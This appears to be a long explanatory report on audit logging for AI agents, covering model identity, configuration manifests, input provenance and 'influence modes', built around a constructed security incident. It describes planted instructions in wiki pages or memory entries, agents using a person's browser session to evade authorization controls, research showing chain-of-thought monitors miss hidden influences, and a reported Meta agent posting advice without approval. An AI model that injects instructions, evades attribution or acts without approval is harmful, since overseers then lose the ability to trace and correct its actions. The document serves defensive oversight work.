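When an agent acts under a person's login, the record looks cleaner but may be more misleading. Cursor lets users set up automations that can approve pull requests if granted the right. Such an automation runs under the login of the user who configured it until somebody transfers it to the team, and then under a shared service account. Before the transfer, an approval may therefore carry the name of somebody who configured the automation months earlier and took no part in it. After the transfer, the record no longer names that person, and Farrag and Saber found no statement that GitHub would mark the service account's actions with `actor_is_agent`.

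South notes that some agents operate a browser the way a person does, which bypasses the authorization controls that services apply to programs. If such an agent worked in a browser where Ruiz had already signed in, the account service would receive Ruiz's session with no `act` claim and record that a person acted. A passkey, which Kasselman and colleagues recommend for signing in, would show that Ruiz was probably present when the session started, but not that Ruiz made each click.

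"Person" is the least reliable of the three origins because systems usually record it when they find no evidence of an agent, such as a delegation token. Unless the firm can rule out that an agent was using the person's session, "no agent identified" would be a more accurate entry.

Users can also switch attribution off. Claude Code has three settings that together remove all mention of the agent from its work. Users may do this for innocent reasons, such as keeping commit messages tidy. But because they can do it, a missing co-author line is weak evidence that a person wrote the code. A firm that wants to rely on these lines should control the settings centrally and keep a record of agent activity where developers can't edit it.

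### The two log lines with their origins

With the origin fields added, the two log lines from the constructed incident look like this:

```
02:14  user: ruiz              disabled 12 accounts     success
       origin: agent for a named person
       subject: ruiz           actor: security-assistant-07

02:16  user: service account   changed firewall rule    success
       origin: agent
       subject: none           actor: security-assistant-07
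       through: response-playbook
```

The colleague who reads the log the next morning can now see that the same assistant made both changes, and that it didn't use Ruiz's permission for the firewall change.

The entry for 02:16 treats the playbook as a tool in the assistant's chain, to record that it ran because of what the assistant concluded. This is a judgement. The playbook follows fixed steps, so it isn't an agent, and somebody could reasonably argue that ordinary automation changed the firewall. The entry lists the playbook separately so that a reader who disagrees can see how the change happened.

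The second entry is also harder to produce. At 02:14 the account service can take both names from the token. At 02:16 the playbook signs in to the firewall with its own service account, and it receives the assistant's verdict as data rather than as a token. This isn't delegation in the OAuth sense, so no `act` claim will appear, however the firm sets up its authorization server. The firm has to configure the playbook to copy the assistant's identifier from the verdict into each change it requests, and configure the firewall to log it. The firewall still can't verify the identifier, so an investigator should check it against the assistant's own record of the verdict.

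## Recording the model, its configuration and its context

The name `security-assistant-07` can stay in the log for years while the firm replaces the model behind it, rewrites its instructions and gives it new tools. To explain the assistant's verdict in the constructed incident, an investigator needs to know which model answered that night, how the firm had configured it, and what material it received. The model and its configuration belong under model identity, and the context identifier leads to the material.

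### The model requested and the model that answered

The harness specifies a model by name in its request, and the reply usually includes the name of the model that produced it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a vocabulary for logging model calls that is still in development, has a separate field for each name. Its examples show a request for `gpt-4` and a reply from `gpt-4-0613`.

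The names can differ because the requested one is an alias, which the provider can point to another model. For instance, `gpt-5.6` points to `gpt-5.6-sol`, one of three models in that family, in OpenAI's *Changelog*. Another alias, `chat-latest`, points to the newest model available to paying ChatGPT users, and OpenAI updated it on October 7. A log that keeps only the requested name would show `chat-latest` before and after that date, even though different models probably answered.

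The format of a model name doesn't indicate whether the name is fixed, meaning that it always refers to the same version. Anthropic treats `claude-sonnet-4-5` as an alias for the newest dated version of that model, while `claude-sonnet-4-6`, in the same format, is fixed. Anthropic promises not to change the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) or the configuration behind a fixed name, though a customer can't check this from outside. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists only `gpt-6-astra` under a heading that covers both fixed versions and aliases, so that name could be either.

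If the reply names the exact model version, the firm should log it. Otherwise, the firm may be able to look up which version the alias refers to. Anthropic's *Get a Model* describes a call that does this, but the firm has to make the call when the action happens, because a month later the alias may point to a newer version.

A harness update can also undo a user's choice of model version. If a user's personal settings specify `claude-fable-5`, Claude Code replaces that name with the alias `fable` the first time the user runs version 2.1.257 or later. The alias may later refer to a different model version. Claude Code shows a short notice of the change once. It does not change settings that an organization manages centrally, which is a good reason to set the model there.

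### Fallback, fine-tuned variants and open-weight files

Sometimes the requested model isn't the one that answers. When safety classifiers flag a request to one of Anthropic's Fable models, Claude Code automatically falls back to another model. Anthropic notes that this happens most often with requests about cybersecurity and biology. A security assistant routinely processes material about attacks, so a fallback could easily occur during the incident that investigators most want to understand.

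The provider can also switch a request to a fallback model. Anthropic offers this as a beta feature, and its description of each model lists the models that may replace it. The firm's software might then send one request and receive an ordinary-looking reply from a substitute. Because the model can change between steps of a conversation, the log needs to name the model that answered each call.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, produces a different model that people may still call by the old name. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, a fine-tuned model should have a more specific name than its base model. The firm should also record which base model and training data it used, since unwanted behavior could come from either.

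If the firm runs an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for download, it can identify the model by recording a hash of each weight file. Anyone who later has the files can recompute the hashes and compare them. Names are especially unreliable for these models because people publish compressed and modified copies under almost identical ones. The firm should also hash the accompanying files that convert text into the model's input.

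This doesn't work when another company hosts the open-weight model, since the firm never sees the files. OpenTelemetry also warns that logging software only infers the provider's name it records. Many hosts accept requests in OpenAI's format, so software built for that format may record "openai" when another company ran the model.

### Recording the configuration as one hash

The same model can behave very differently under different settings. The examples in this table are possible changes at the payments firm in the constructed incident.

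| Setting | What it is | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before any request | A new line about containing threats quickly leads the assistant to propose disabling twelve accounts instead of two |
| Tool definitions | The name, description and arguments of each tool | A vague description leads the model to block a whole subnet when it meant to block one address |
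| Harness version | The release of the software that runs the agent | An update shortens long alerts before the model receives them |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | How the software picks among likely next words, and how much text the model may generate before it answers | A lower limit cuts the analysis short |
| Safety filters | Software that checks inputs or outputs | A stricter filter blocks part of an alert or sends the request to another model |
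| Permission policy | Rules about which actions may run without approval | A looser rule lets the playbook change the firewall unattended |

Writing all of this into every log entry would be wasteful, because the firm may make thousands of calls with the same settings. It can instead list the settings in one file, called a manifest, and store the file once. Each log entry then needs only the manifest's hash:

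```
manifest, stored under its own hash (e19d...)
  harness:            3.8.1
  system prompt:      hash 7c1e...
  tool definitions:   hash b40a...
  sampling:           temperature 0.2, output limit 4000
  reasoning effort:   high
  safety filters:     firm's filter 2.3, provider's filter unknown
  permission policy:  version 5

log entry
  model requested:    examplemodel-latest
  model answered:     examplemodel-2026-08-19
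  configuration:      e19d...
```

The harness first hashes the long texts, such as the system prompt, and saves a copy of each. It puts those hashes and the short settings into the manifest in a fixed order, because a different order would give a different hash for the same settings. Then it hashes the manifest, saves it, and copies the manifest's hash into each entry. An investigator starts from an entry, fetches the manifest and then the texts, and recomputes their hashes to confirm that nobody has altered them.

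If the system prompt includes details that change with every call, such as the current time, each call will produce a new hash, and the hash will no longer group calls that used the same settings. It's better to hash the prompt template and record the changing details in each call's log entry.

OpenTelemetry recommends against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. Recording a hash instead avoids most of that problem and makes changes easy to notice. If the assistant started proposing larger batches on a Tuesday, an analyst can check whether the configuration hash changed that day, then compare the two manifests to find the setting responsible. The manifest can't cover what the provider keeps private, so marking those fields "unknown" is more accurate than leaving them empty.

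Existing guidance on AI documentation offers little help with this wider configuration. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), the NIST draft AI 300-1, covers datasets and models but leaves whole AI systems "to future work". The draft defines a model as only the architecture and the learned parameters, so it doesn't cover the firm's permission policy or even a safety classifier that a provider always runs alongside the model. Its suggested fields for the model include a version identifier and, optionally, a cryptographic signature of the model file and an account of the earlier models from which the model was derived.

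Amironesei and Dunietz explain, reasonably, that NIST considers documentation of whole systems less mature and found no principled way to include some surrounding components while excluding others. But a firm could follow the draft and still have no description of the agent that acted. Zhao points out that checking whether the deployed agent is the documented one requires matching identifiers for the model, the tool definitions and each control, such as an approval step. In September 2026, Zhao asked NIST to have tool definitions documented along with the model. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil society group, has also asked for more guidance on whole systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. NIST accepted comments until September 16 for the next revision, which may be the final one.

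### From the conversation down to the tool call

Context identifiers nest, from the whole conversation down to a single tool call. Products define terms such as "conversation" and "tool call" somewhat differently, so a firm should write down its own definitions.

| Identifier | What it covers | Example from the constructed incident |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A whole session, with all its messages | Everything that passed between the assistant and Ruiz about the alert |
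| Turn | One request and all the agent's work until it responds | The alert arrives, and the assistant proposes disabling twelve accounts |
| Step | One model call and the tool calls that follow from it | The model reads the alert and requests a page about the network |
| Trace and span | One request's path through several services, and one piece of work along it | The request to disable `billing-export` passes through the gateway to the account service |
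| Tool call | One request by the model to use one tool | Disable `billing-export` |

A conversation identifier is enough to find the right session, but too broad to find the cause of one action. A tool call identifier picks out a single call. The harness can attach it to both the request and the result, so each result can be matched to its request when the model makes several calls at once. If Ruiz accepts a batch of twelve accounts, the log should contain one proposal and twelve tool calls, each linked to it.

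Engineers choose where a trace begins and ends, so it may cover a whole turn or only one step. Tracing systems also often save only a sample of requests to reduce costs. A sample is enough to find slow services but can't be relied on to include a particular firewall change. The firm should save the identifiers for every security action, even when it discards the rest of the trace.

Some links are missing unless developers add them. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, logging software should record a conversation identifier when one is readily available, but an application that manages its own message history may have to supply it. The playbook in the constructed incident may start a new trace at 02:16, so it should copy the conversation identifier from the verdict along with the assistant's identifier.

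Even a perfect set of these identifiers does not record what the person was doing. Taufer, Ng and colleagues argue in *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026) that current telemetry records prompts, replies and tool calls but not the situation that led someone to ask for help. They built software that saves the code a student is working on, and any resulting error, with each request to an AI assistant. They tried it in a university course with 35 students and four assignments.

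In 37 of the 140 student-assignment pairs, the software recorded no requests for help. It was impossible to tell from the AI log alone whether a student was doing well or was stuck and never asked. The students' notebooks made it possible to tell because they showed what code the students had run. Security analysts work differently from students, but the payments firm could apply the same idea with little effort by saving which alert Ruiz had open and which screen Ruiz visited next.

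### Where the model's information came from

An agent's input usually includes much more than the user's request. The harness may add documents from a search, notes the agent saved during earlier conversations (its memory), and tool results. The model receives all of this as text, and an instruction hidden in a document can affect it much as an instruction from Ruiz would.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping two maps of an agent's work, one of who gave whom permission to act, which the previous section covered, and one of where information came from and where it could go. A mailbox appears on both maps, because the agent needs permission to read it and its messages may contain an attacker's instructions. A complete record of permissions could therefore show that Ruiz authorized the assistant to read the mailbox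 but omit the stranger whose email changed what the assistant did next.

Each input needs an entry for its source:

- For a retrieved document, record its identifier, its version, and the passage that the model actually received.
- For a memory entry, record the conversation and step that created it. An attacker may have planted it weeks before it did any harm.
- For a tool result, record the tool, the arguments, and the origin of the content if somebody outside the firm wrote it.

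It is easy to forget to record the version of a retrieved document. OpenTelemetry's optional field for retrieved documents asks for at least an identifier and a relevance score, but a wiki page can keep the same identifier through a hundred edits, so the identifier alone may not show which version was retrieved.

### Following the links back to a document

Suppose the action record for the firewall change in the constructed incident includes these lines:

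```
02:16  changed firewall rule: blocked a subnet
       verdict:       v-3391
       conversation:  c-2207    turn: 1    step: 3
       inputs to step 3:
         alert     a-7714       source: intrusion detection
         document  net-ranges   version 7, source: internal wiki
         memory    m-052        created in conversation c-1980
```

The investigator starts with the verdict, because the playbook acted on it and the model made no tool call for the block. The investigator then traces the verdict to step 3, whose record lists the three inputs. Version 7 of the wiki page describes the subnet as a retired test network, although payment servers now use it.

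The wiki's edit history can show how the wrong description got there. If the network team wrote it two years ago and later moved the payment servers, the page is outdated. If an unfamiliar account added the line at 01:50 that night, somebody probably planted it, and the investigator would look into that account next. If the wrong description had been in the memory entry instead, the investigator would open conversation `c-1980` and look for its source there.

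The firm can also follow the links in the other direction, searching for every other action that had version 7 among its inputs once it knows that version 7 is wrong. But the links show only that the model received the page, and the model might have reached the same verdict from the alert alone. To test that, investigators would have to rerun the step without the page.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) provides a formal model for such links. It extends W3C PROV, a web standard for describing how a piece of data came about. PROV distinguishes data, the activities that use or produce it, and the "agents" responsible, which can be people or software. PROV-AGENT adds AI agents, tool runs and model calls. Each model call links to its prompt, the model used and the response, and each tool run links to the model calls that informed it.

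The result is a graph, and Souza and colleagues designed it to answer four questions:

- Which input data led an agent to a particular decision?
- How did that decision influence the rest of the work?
- Which later outputs did a particular interaction affect?
- Where did wrong data originate, and which decisions or tasks passed it on?

They applied the model to a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, sensors collect data, a physics model predicts the effect of several possible settings, and another program scores them. An agent then sends the scores to GPT-4o, which chooses a setting, and that choice becomes part of the input for the next layer. If one layer comes out wrong, an engineer can follow the graph back through the agent's decision, the response, the prompt and the scores to the sensor data, and then to the decision for the layer before. A print may have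 thousands of layers, so doing this by hand from separate logs would be impractical.

The design seems well suited to security investigations, but Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was also still under development. Their software can capture events in several ways. The simplest for an agent's tools is for a developer to add a marker to each tool's code, but a forgotten marker could leave a gap in the graph if nothing else captured the run. The software records only an agent's identifier and name, although the data model allows for more, so a firm would need to add the configuration hash.

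### Keeping the text, a hash or a reference

The firm can save each input in full, only its hash, or a reference to the stored original. The choice limits what an investigator can do later.

| What the firm keeps | What an investigator can do | What an investigator can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Read it, search it for hidden instructions, and give it to a model again | Prove from the text alone that nobody has changed it |
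| Hash | Confirm that a copy from elsewhere matches the original exactly | Learn what the input was if no copy survives |
| Reference | Open the source, and its earlier versions if the source keeps them | Recover the original if somebody has overwritten or deleted it |

In Zhao's hypothetical law firm, the agent's log and the mail gateway each contain a hash of an email attachment. If the hashes match, an auditor knows, without opening a confidential document, that the file that left the firm is the one the agent logged.

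Even a small difference in the text changes its hash, though. Search tools often give the model a few paragraphs of a document, and a hash of the whole document won't match those paragraphs. The firm should hash exactly the text the model received and keep a separate reference to the document.

OpenTelemetry recommends not recording prompts, inputs or outputs by default, because they tend to be sensitive and large. Firms can put the full text in the telemetry, or store it elsewhere and log a reference to it. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, since the firm can then restrict who reads the text. OpenTelemetry has no standard format for the references yet.

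For actions that change accounts, firewalls or payments, the separate store combined with a hash seems best, because the investigator can read the text and check that it matches what the harness logged at the time. For routine questions that lead to no action, a hash and a versioned reference may be enough.

### Why a rerun may give a different answer

A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are picked. One different token early in a reply can lead to a different conclusion, so given the same input, the assistant might propose disabling twelve accounts on one run and three on the next.

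Some providers accept a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result. Differences in hardware, or in how a provider groups requests from several customers, can slightly change the arithmetic and so change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. This can happen even with the temperature set to zero.

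Agents add further variation because the world changes between runs. If the assistant looks up the twelve accounts the next morning, it will find them disabled, which is hardly the situation it faced at 02:14. For a useful rerun the firm has to keep:

- the exact model version, the configuration manifest, and the seed if there was one
- every message in its original order
- the tool results, documents and memory entries as the model received them
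- the date and time that the harness gave the model

With these, an investigator can replay the saved tool results instead of calling the tools again. One rerun proves little, so the investigator needs several to learn how often the model returns the same verdict.

The model may be harder to keep than its inputs. *Clarification needed*, a user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a notice that several dated versions of GPT-5 will shut down on December 10, 2026, including `GPT-5-2025-08-07`, sixteen months after the date in its name. After that, a firm that relied on that version could rerun an old incident only on a different model, and a different result would be hard to interpret.

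Providers give warning before they remove a model. In a June 2026 notice on its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI gave users of some image models six months before removal. A firm with an open investigation can use that time to finish its reruns, and a firm that uses an open-weight model can keep the files for as long as it likes.

### What the model's stated reasoning adds

Many models generate reasoning before their answer. Suppose the assistant's reasoning in the constructed incident includes the sentence "net-ranges lists this subnet as a retired test network, so blocking it is safe." The investigator can use this lead to decide which of the three inputs to check first, which may save hours.

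But the reasoning doesn't prove what caused the verdict. The model generates its reasoning as text, in the same way as its answer, and that text can leave out something that influenced the answer. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, tested this with seven models. In one set of tasks, the models made everyday choices such as booking a flight, first without an irrelevant detail and then with one, such as a passing remark that people had criticized one airline's labor practices. When the detail changed a model's choice, a second model read the reasoning and judged whether the detail had played a part.

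Even with the exact detail to look for, the second model detected the influence in only 16% of the changed choices. Some added instructions, of the kind a developer might write to keep a model focused on practical matters, lowered this to as little as 5%, although the details still affected the choices. This should concern a firm whose system prompt tells its security assistant to discuss only technical facts, because that instruction could make the reasoning look better without improving the verdict.

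When the detail affected a model's choice of programming library, this usually showed in its reasoning. When a model had to connect several facts before the detail could affect its everyday choices, the second model's detection rate rose from 12%, but only to 51%. Reasoning seems more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer.

Conversely, a model can cite a document that made no difference to its verdict, which it would have reached from the alert alone. An investigator who relies on the sentence about `net-ranges` might correct the wiki page and leave the real cause unfixed.

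The reasoning the firm receives may also be incomplete. In Duzan and Cooper Stickland's test, the provider returned only summaries of the three Claude models' reasoning. The log should therefore record whether the reasoning is complete or summarized, and keep the text separate from the fields that describe what happened. A colleague who finds "subnet belongs to a retired network" under the heading "reason" could easily assume somebody had checked it.

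## Recording how far the AI was involved

The influence mode records what happened to a model's verdict after the model reached it. An analyst may have read the verdict and ignored it, accepted it with one click, or never seen it because a playbook acted on it first. Model identity and the context identifier can show that a particular model reached the verdict after receiving a particular wiki page, but not what happened next.

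No standard seems to define a list of influence modes. The minimum audit fields in the AIMS draft don't include one, and the products described below use their own values. The seven modes in this table are therefore provisional, and a firm could reasonably merge or split some of them.

| Mode | What happened | Events that establish it |
|---|---|---|
| None | No AI output reached whoever carried out the action | A system that logs all AI output for the case has no entry |
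| Informed | A person saw AI output, then acted without accepting a proposal in the tool | The output appeared on the person's screen before the action |
| Suggested and accepted | The AI proposed a specific action and a person approved it unchanged | A proposal, an acceptance, and an action that matches the proposal |
| Suggested and edited | A person changed the proposal before it took effect | A proposal, an acceptance, and an action that differs from the proposal |
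| Suggested and rejected | A person turned the proposal down | A proposal and a refusal |
| Applied unless stopped | Software announced the action, waited, and went ahead because nobody objected | A notice with a deadline, and no stop before the deadline |
| Applied automatically | Software acted on the AI's output without asking anybody | An action linked to the output, and the rule that let it through |

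It's safer to log the events and work out the mode from them than to log only the mode. Two investigators may disagree about whether an analyst was "informed", but they can both check whether a summary appeared on the analyst's screen at 02:13.

### Borderline cases

Recording "none" has the same weakness as recording the origin as "person", since both depend on finding no sign of AI. An analyst may have asked a chatbot on a personal phone, for example, so "unknown" is often more accurate.

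People also carry out suggestions by hand. In the constructed incident, Ruiz could have read the assistant's proposal and typed the commands into an admin console instead of pressing the accept button. The effect would be the same, but the log would record the mode as "informed" because there would be no acceptance event. A firm can catch some of these cases by comparing each manual action with the proposals on the person's screen in the preceding minutes and marking any match in the log.

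In a batch, giving each action its own mode is clearer than giving the whole batch one. If Ruiz had removed two of the twelve accounts before accepting, "suggested and edited" would be true of the batch but wouldn't show what happened to any one account. Separate modes would show ten accepted and two rejected. When somebody edits a single action, the log needs both the suggested and the edited version, because "edited" could mean a corrected typo in a comment or a different target address.

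"Applied unless stopped" should mean that somebody had a real chance to stop the action. If the playbook had shown a ten-second countdown at 02:16 on a screen that nobody was using, "applied automatically" would describe the event better. To tell which label applies, an investigator needs to know who received the notice, how long they had, and whether they were signed in. If somebody does stop the action, "suggested and rejected" fits.

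### Levels of automation

Engineers have classified how people and computers divide work for almost fifty years. Sheridan and Verplank, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), studied how people could direct underwater robots from a distance, and proposed a ten-level scale. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens gave a version of it in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. From level 7 upward it acts first, and the levels differ in whether it tells the person afterwards. At level 10 it ignores the person.

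Several influence modes resemble these levels, such as "suggested and accepted" (level 5) and "applied unless stopped" (level 6). But the scale describes how designers divide the work, so it doesn't capture what happened on a particular occasion, as a log must. A person can accept, edit or refuse a level 5 system's suggestions, so the working set needs three modes for that one level.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also argued that a single level isn't enough to describe a system. They separated four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. The two actions in the constructed incident show why this matters for a log.

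| Function | 02:14, twelve accounts | 02:16, subnet |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | The assistant collected the alert and other material | The assistant collected the same material |
| Analysis | The assistant reached a verdict | The playbook used the same verdict |
| Decision | The assistant proposed, and Ruiz accepted | The playbook's rule turned the verdict into a block |
| Execution | The assistant disabled the accounts | The playbook changed the firewall |

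In a log with one number per action, 02:14 would be level 5. So would a night when Ruiz spent half an hour collecting and reading the evidence, then accepted a proposal that agreed with Ruiz's own conclusion. Ruiz's approval would mean much more then. At 02:14 the assistant had also chosen and interpreted the evidence, so Ruiz could at most have checked its decision.

A firm needn't fill in four modes for every action. The influence mode can describe the decision, the list of inputs already shows what the assistant gathered, and one extra field can show whether the approver opened any of it. If Ruiz opened none of the sources, the entries could look like this:

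```
02:14  disabled account: billing-export
       mode: suggested and accepted      batch: 12 accounts
       proposal shown: 02:14:06          accepted: 02:14:15
       sources opened by approver: none

02:16  changed firewall rule: blocked a subnet
       mode: applied automatically       rule: response-playbook
       notice shown before the change: none
```

Rogers and Crisan (2023), in *Tracing and Visualizing Human-ML/AI Collaborative Processes through Artifacts of Data Work*, mention another scale, with six levels, for automated machine learning. They instead classify what people and software produce during the work, such as goals, datasets and model choices, and record how and when each was produced. This seems closer to what an investigator needs, since a level can't show which step went wrong.

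### Decisions that coding agents export

Coding agents already export something close to an influence mode. Claude Code exports the accept and reject decisions mentioned earlier as `tool_decision` events, and Anthropic documents six values for the source of each decision. The right-hand column below is an interpretation, since Anthropic doesn't use the working set.

| Source | What happened | Likely influence mode |
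|---|---|---|
| `user_temporary` | The user approved the call once, or allowed similar file access for the rest of the session | Suggested and accepted |
| `user_permanent` | The user approved it and asked not to see the prompt again | Suggested and accepted |
| `user_reject` | The user chose "No" | Suggested and rejected |
| `user_abort` | The user dismissed the prompt without answering | Suggested and rejected, though perhaps without a judgement |
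| `hook` | A script attached to Claude Code returned the decision | Applied automatically, if the call went ahead |
| `config` | Settings decided without a prompt | Applied automatically, if the call went ahead |

Anthropic uses the same six values for Cowork, another of its agents.

The mapping fails when a user gives standing permission. Suppose a developer chooses "don't ask again" for a command, and the agent then runs it forty more times. In an ordinary interactive session, the log contains one `user_permanent` and forty `config` entries, which is accurate. In a session that another program starts through Anthropic's development kit, all forty-one entries carry `user_permanent`. Anyone counting human approvals in that log would find forty-one, although the developer made one choice. The firm therefore also needs to record the type of session.

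The `config` value is also broad. It can mean that a company policy or the user's own rule allowed the call, that the user had switched to a more permissive mode, or that Claude Code classes the tool as safe. The event doesn't show which. Claude Code also writes `config` when the permission prompt fails, for example because the connection closed while the request was waiting. Versions before 2.1.216 reported these failures as `user_reject`, so an old log may contain refusals that no person made. A separate event records each change of permission mode, so an investigator can find out which mode was active when a call ran.

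Edits are harder to find because the log records each decision only as "accept" or "reject". If the permission step rewrites a tool's input before the call runs, the arguments in the decision event can differ from those in the result event. An investigator can infer an edit by comparing the two, but only if the firm has turned on the setting that exports the arguments.

Claude Code can also measure how long a call waited for permission. If the assistant in the constructed incident ran on similar software, this measurement would provide the nine-second figure. It is part of a tracing feature that is still in beta and off by default.

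Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an event with almost the same name. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* described it as showing whether a call was approved or denied and whether the decision came from the configuration or the user. The page also described a setting that sends eligible approval requests to an automatic reviewer instead of a person. *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly* (gabec-openai, 2026), a change to Codex's code, added a third source, `automated_reviewer`, for the reviewer's approvals.

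That value helps prevent the serious mistake of reading an AI's approval as a person's. When one AI system proposes an action and another approves it, the log contains a proposal and an approval, just as it would if a person had approved the action. But no person took part, so the mode is "applied automatically". A firm that built its searches on the two documented values, and treated everything other than `config` as human, would count the AI reviewer's approvals as a person's.

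Records of human review can contain even less detail. According to Farrag and Saber, GitHub's audit log records that somebody submitted a review of a code change, but not whether the reviewer approved it. An investigator with only that log can't tell an approval from a request for changes.

### Modes that depend on confidence or risk

In July 2026, GitHub (2026) released a public preview in which agents that manage issues (the entries developers use to track bugs and tasks) rate their own confidence in each change as high, medium or low. High-confidence changes apply automatically, and the others wait as suggestions that a person can accept or decline, one at a time or all at once. The agent also attaches a reason to each change.

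GitHub limits the feature to labels, fields, issue types, assignees and the closing of issues, so it doesn't cover pull requests or code. According to GitHub's setup instructions, whether a change waits for review also depends on a setting for each repository. A log therefore needs to include both the rating and the setting in force at the time, or a reader can't explain why one change waited and a similar one didn't.

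This works well for labels, where mistakes do little harm. In both logs and firewalls, the problem is that the agent supplies the rating, though a security team might worry about this less in a log. An agent that was confidently wrong about a subnet would give its mistake a high rating, which would remove the human check when the firm needed it.

Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026), in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, consider more than confidence. Their design for security teams at financial firms sorts actions into three tiers by type, severity, confidence and reversibility, and each tier requires different evidence of human oversight:

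- Tier 1 covers reversible work such as looking up a suspicious address. The agent proceeds alone.
- Tier 2 covers medium-impact actions and containment that the firm can undo. An analyst has to countersign.
- Tier 3 covers severe or hard-to-reverse actions, those that affect customers, and containment with side effects. A named person has to approve, and the log has to contain a justification.

In one example, someone who seems to be impersonating a client emails to request a transfer of €184,000. The agent rates the finding as medium severity with a confidence of 0.71, which puts it in tier 2, and the work stops until an analyst signs.

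A tier describes the oversight an action should receive, and the influence mode describes the oversight it did receive, so a firm that logs both can search for mismatches. In the constructed incident, blocking a subnet that might carry payments would probably belong in tier 3. Anyone who saw an entry combining tier 3 with "applied automatically" could spot the problem without reconstructing the night's events.

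This depends on the tier being right, and an AI agent assigns the tier in the design. Fatouros and colleagues do require the log to include the reason for each assignment. They haven't yet tested the design, but they propose comparing the agent's choices with labeled examples, which seems like the right first test.

### Marking code as human, AI or mixed

Some records describe the finished work instead of the action. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a proposed open format for recording where code came from. A trace can mark a range of lines as `human`, `ai`, `mixed` or `unknown`, name the model, and link to the conversation that produced them. It can also include a hash of the lines, so that a reader can still identify them if they are moved.

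An explicit `unknown` is useful because "none" is hard to establish. The value `mixed` is less useful to an investigator, because it covers both AI output that a person edited and human code that an AI edited. In the first case a person saw the code last, and in the second the AI may have changed it after the person finished. The format also cannot record rejected suggestions, which leave no lines in the code.

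Agent Trace is at an early stage. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), an entry in the consultancy's guide to new technology, put it in the "Assess" category in April and reported early interest from teams. The specification's schema requires a two-part version number, such as 1.0, but its sample records use 0.1.0, so software that applied the schema strictly would reject them.

### How automated cars record who was driving

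Car regulators faced a similar question earlier, since after a crash a court may need to know whether a person or the car was driving. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes itself within a lane. It requires a storage system to show the interactions between the lane-keeping system and the driver. This is separate from the recorder that saves speed and other physical data around a crash.

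The car's storage system records changes, including when the automation switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or starts an emergency maneuver, and when the driver overrides it. Each entry has a date and time and, where relevant, a reason. An investigator can work out who was driving at any moment from the last change before it, so the system doesn't need an entry for every second.

The regulation also distinguishes a request for the driver to take control from the driver actually taking it. After the request, the automation keeps driving until the driver responds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins a maneuver to reduce the risk, such as slowing to a stop. If a record showed only the request, the driver would appear to have had control during those seconds. Security logs likewise need to record separately when a proposal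 appeared and when somebody accepted it.

The comparison is limited because a car has one driver's seat and a short list of possible states, while several agents and people can contribute to one firewall change. But the regulation gives car manufacturers a common set of events to record, which makers of AI agents don't yet have.

### Why the mode doesn't measure influence

An acceptance shows that somebody pressed a button, but not whether the suggestion changed that person's mind. Ruiz might have disabled the same twelve accounts without it. Advice can also have a large effect when nobody presses a button to accept it.

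A 2026 incident at Meta illustrates the second possibility. The Information reported that a Meta engineer used an in-house agent to analyze a colleague's technical question on an internal forum, and the agent posted an answer there without approval. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an employee acted on the advice, and engineers without authorization could see large amounts of company data for more than two hours. Meta confirmed the incident and rated it at its second-highest severity level, but said that "no user data was mishandled".

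The two actions in the incident had different modes. The agent's post was "applied automatically", and the employee's change was "informed". A log that recorded only accounts would attribute the change to the employee alone, which is the mistake Zeltser warns about. The agent's session belonged to someone else, so a search of the employee's own AI conversations might have found nothing. The forum post connected that session to the employee's change, which is a good reason for agents to attach a conversation identifier to whatever they publish.

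AI systems can influence people more subtly than through advice, by affecting what they ask for. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) studied this in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, using 638 conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Their software used language models to break each goal into requirements, such as a rest stop after lunch in a day's itinerary, and to identify who introduced each requirement and which earlier messages had prompted it.

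The AI systems did almost all of the execution but only 11% to 26% of the shaping of goals. Their share was larger for detailed requirements than for overall aims. As conversations went on, users increasingly added their own requirements in response to something from the AI. In a small sample of these, 60% came after the AI had produced a draft or other material that led the user to ask for more. A security log would correctly attribute such a request to the user but omit what prompted it.

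More autonomous AI systems didn't have more influence over goals. In data analysis, ordinary chat systems introduced 47% of the requirements, compared with 6% for agents that worked more independently. The figures were 33% and 5% for academic writing, and 38% and 18% for planning. The conversations came from two separate datasets, so other differences may explain part of the gap. Still, the figures are a reason not to treat "applied automatically" as the top of a scale of influence.

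Asking people afterwards may not establish how far the AI was involved either. When Kim and colleagues showed ten participants an analysis of their own conversations, their ratings of who had contributed what moved by nearly two points on a five-point scale. The group was small, and the analysis came from a model that can make mistakes, but the result suggests caution about relying on what Ruiz says the next morning about how much the assistant mattered.

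### What physicians did with imperfect advice

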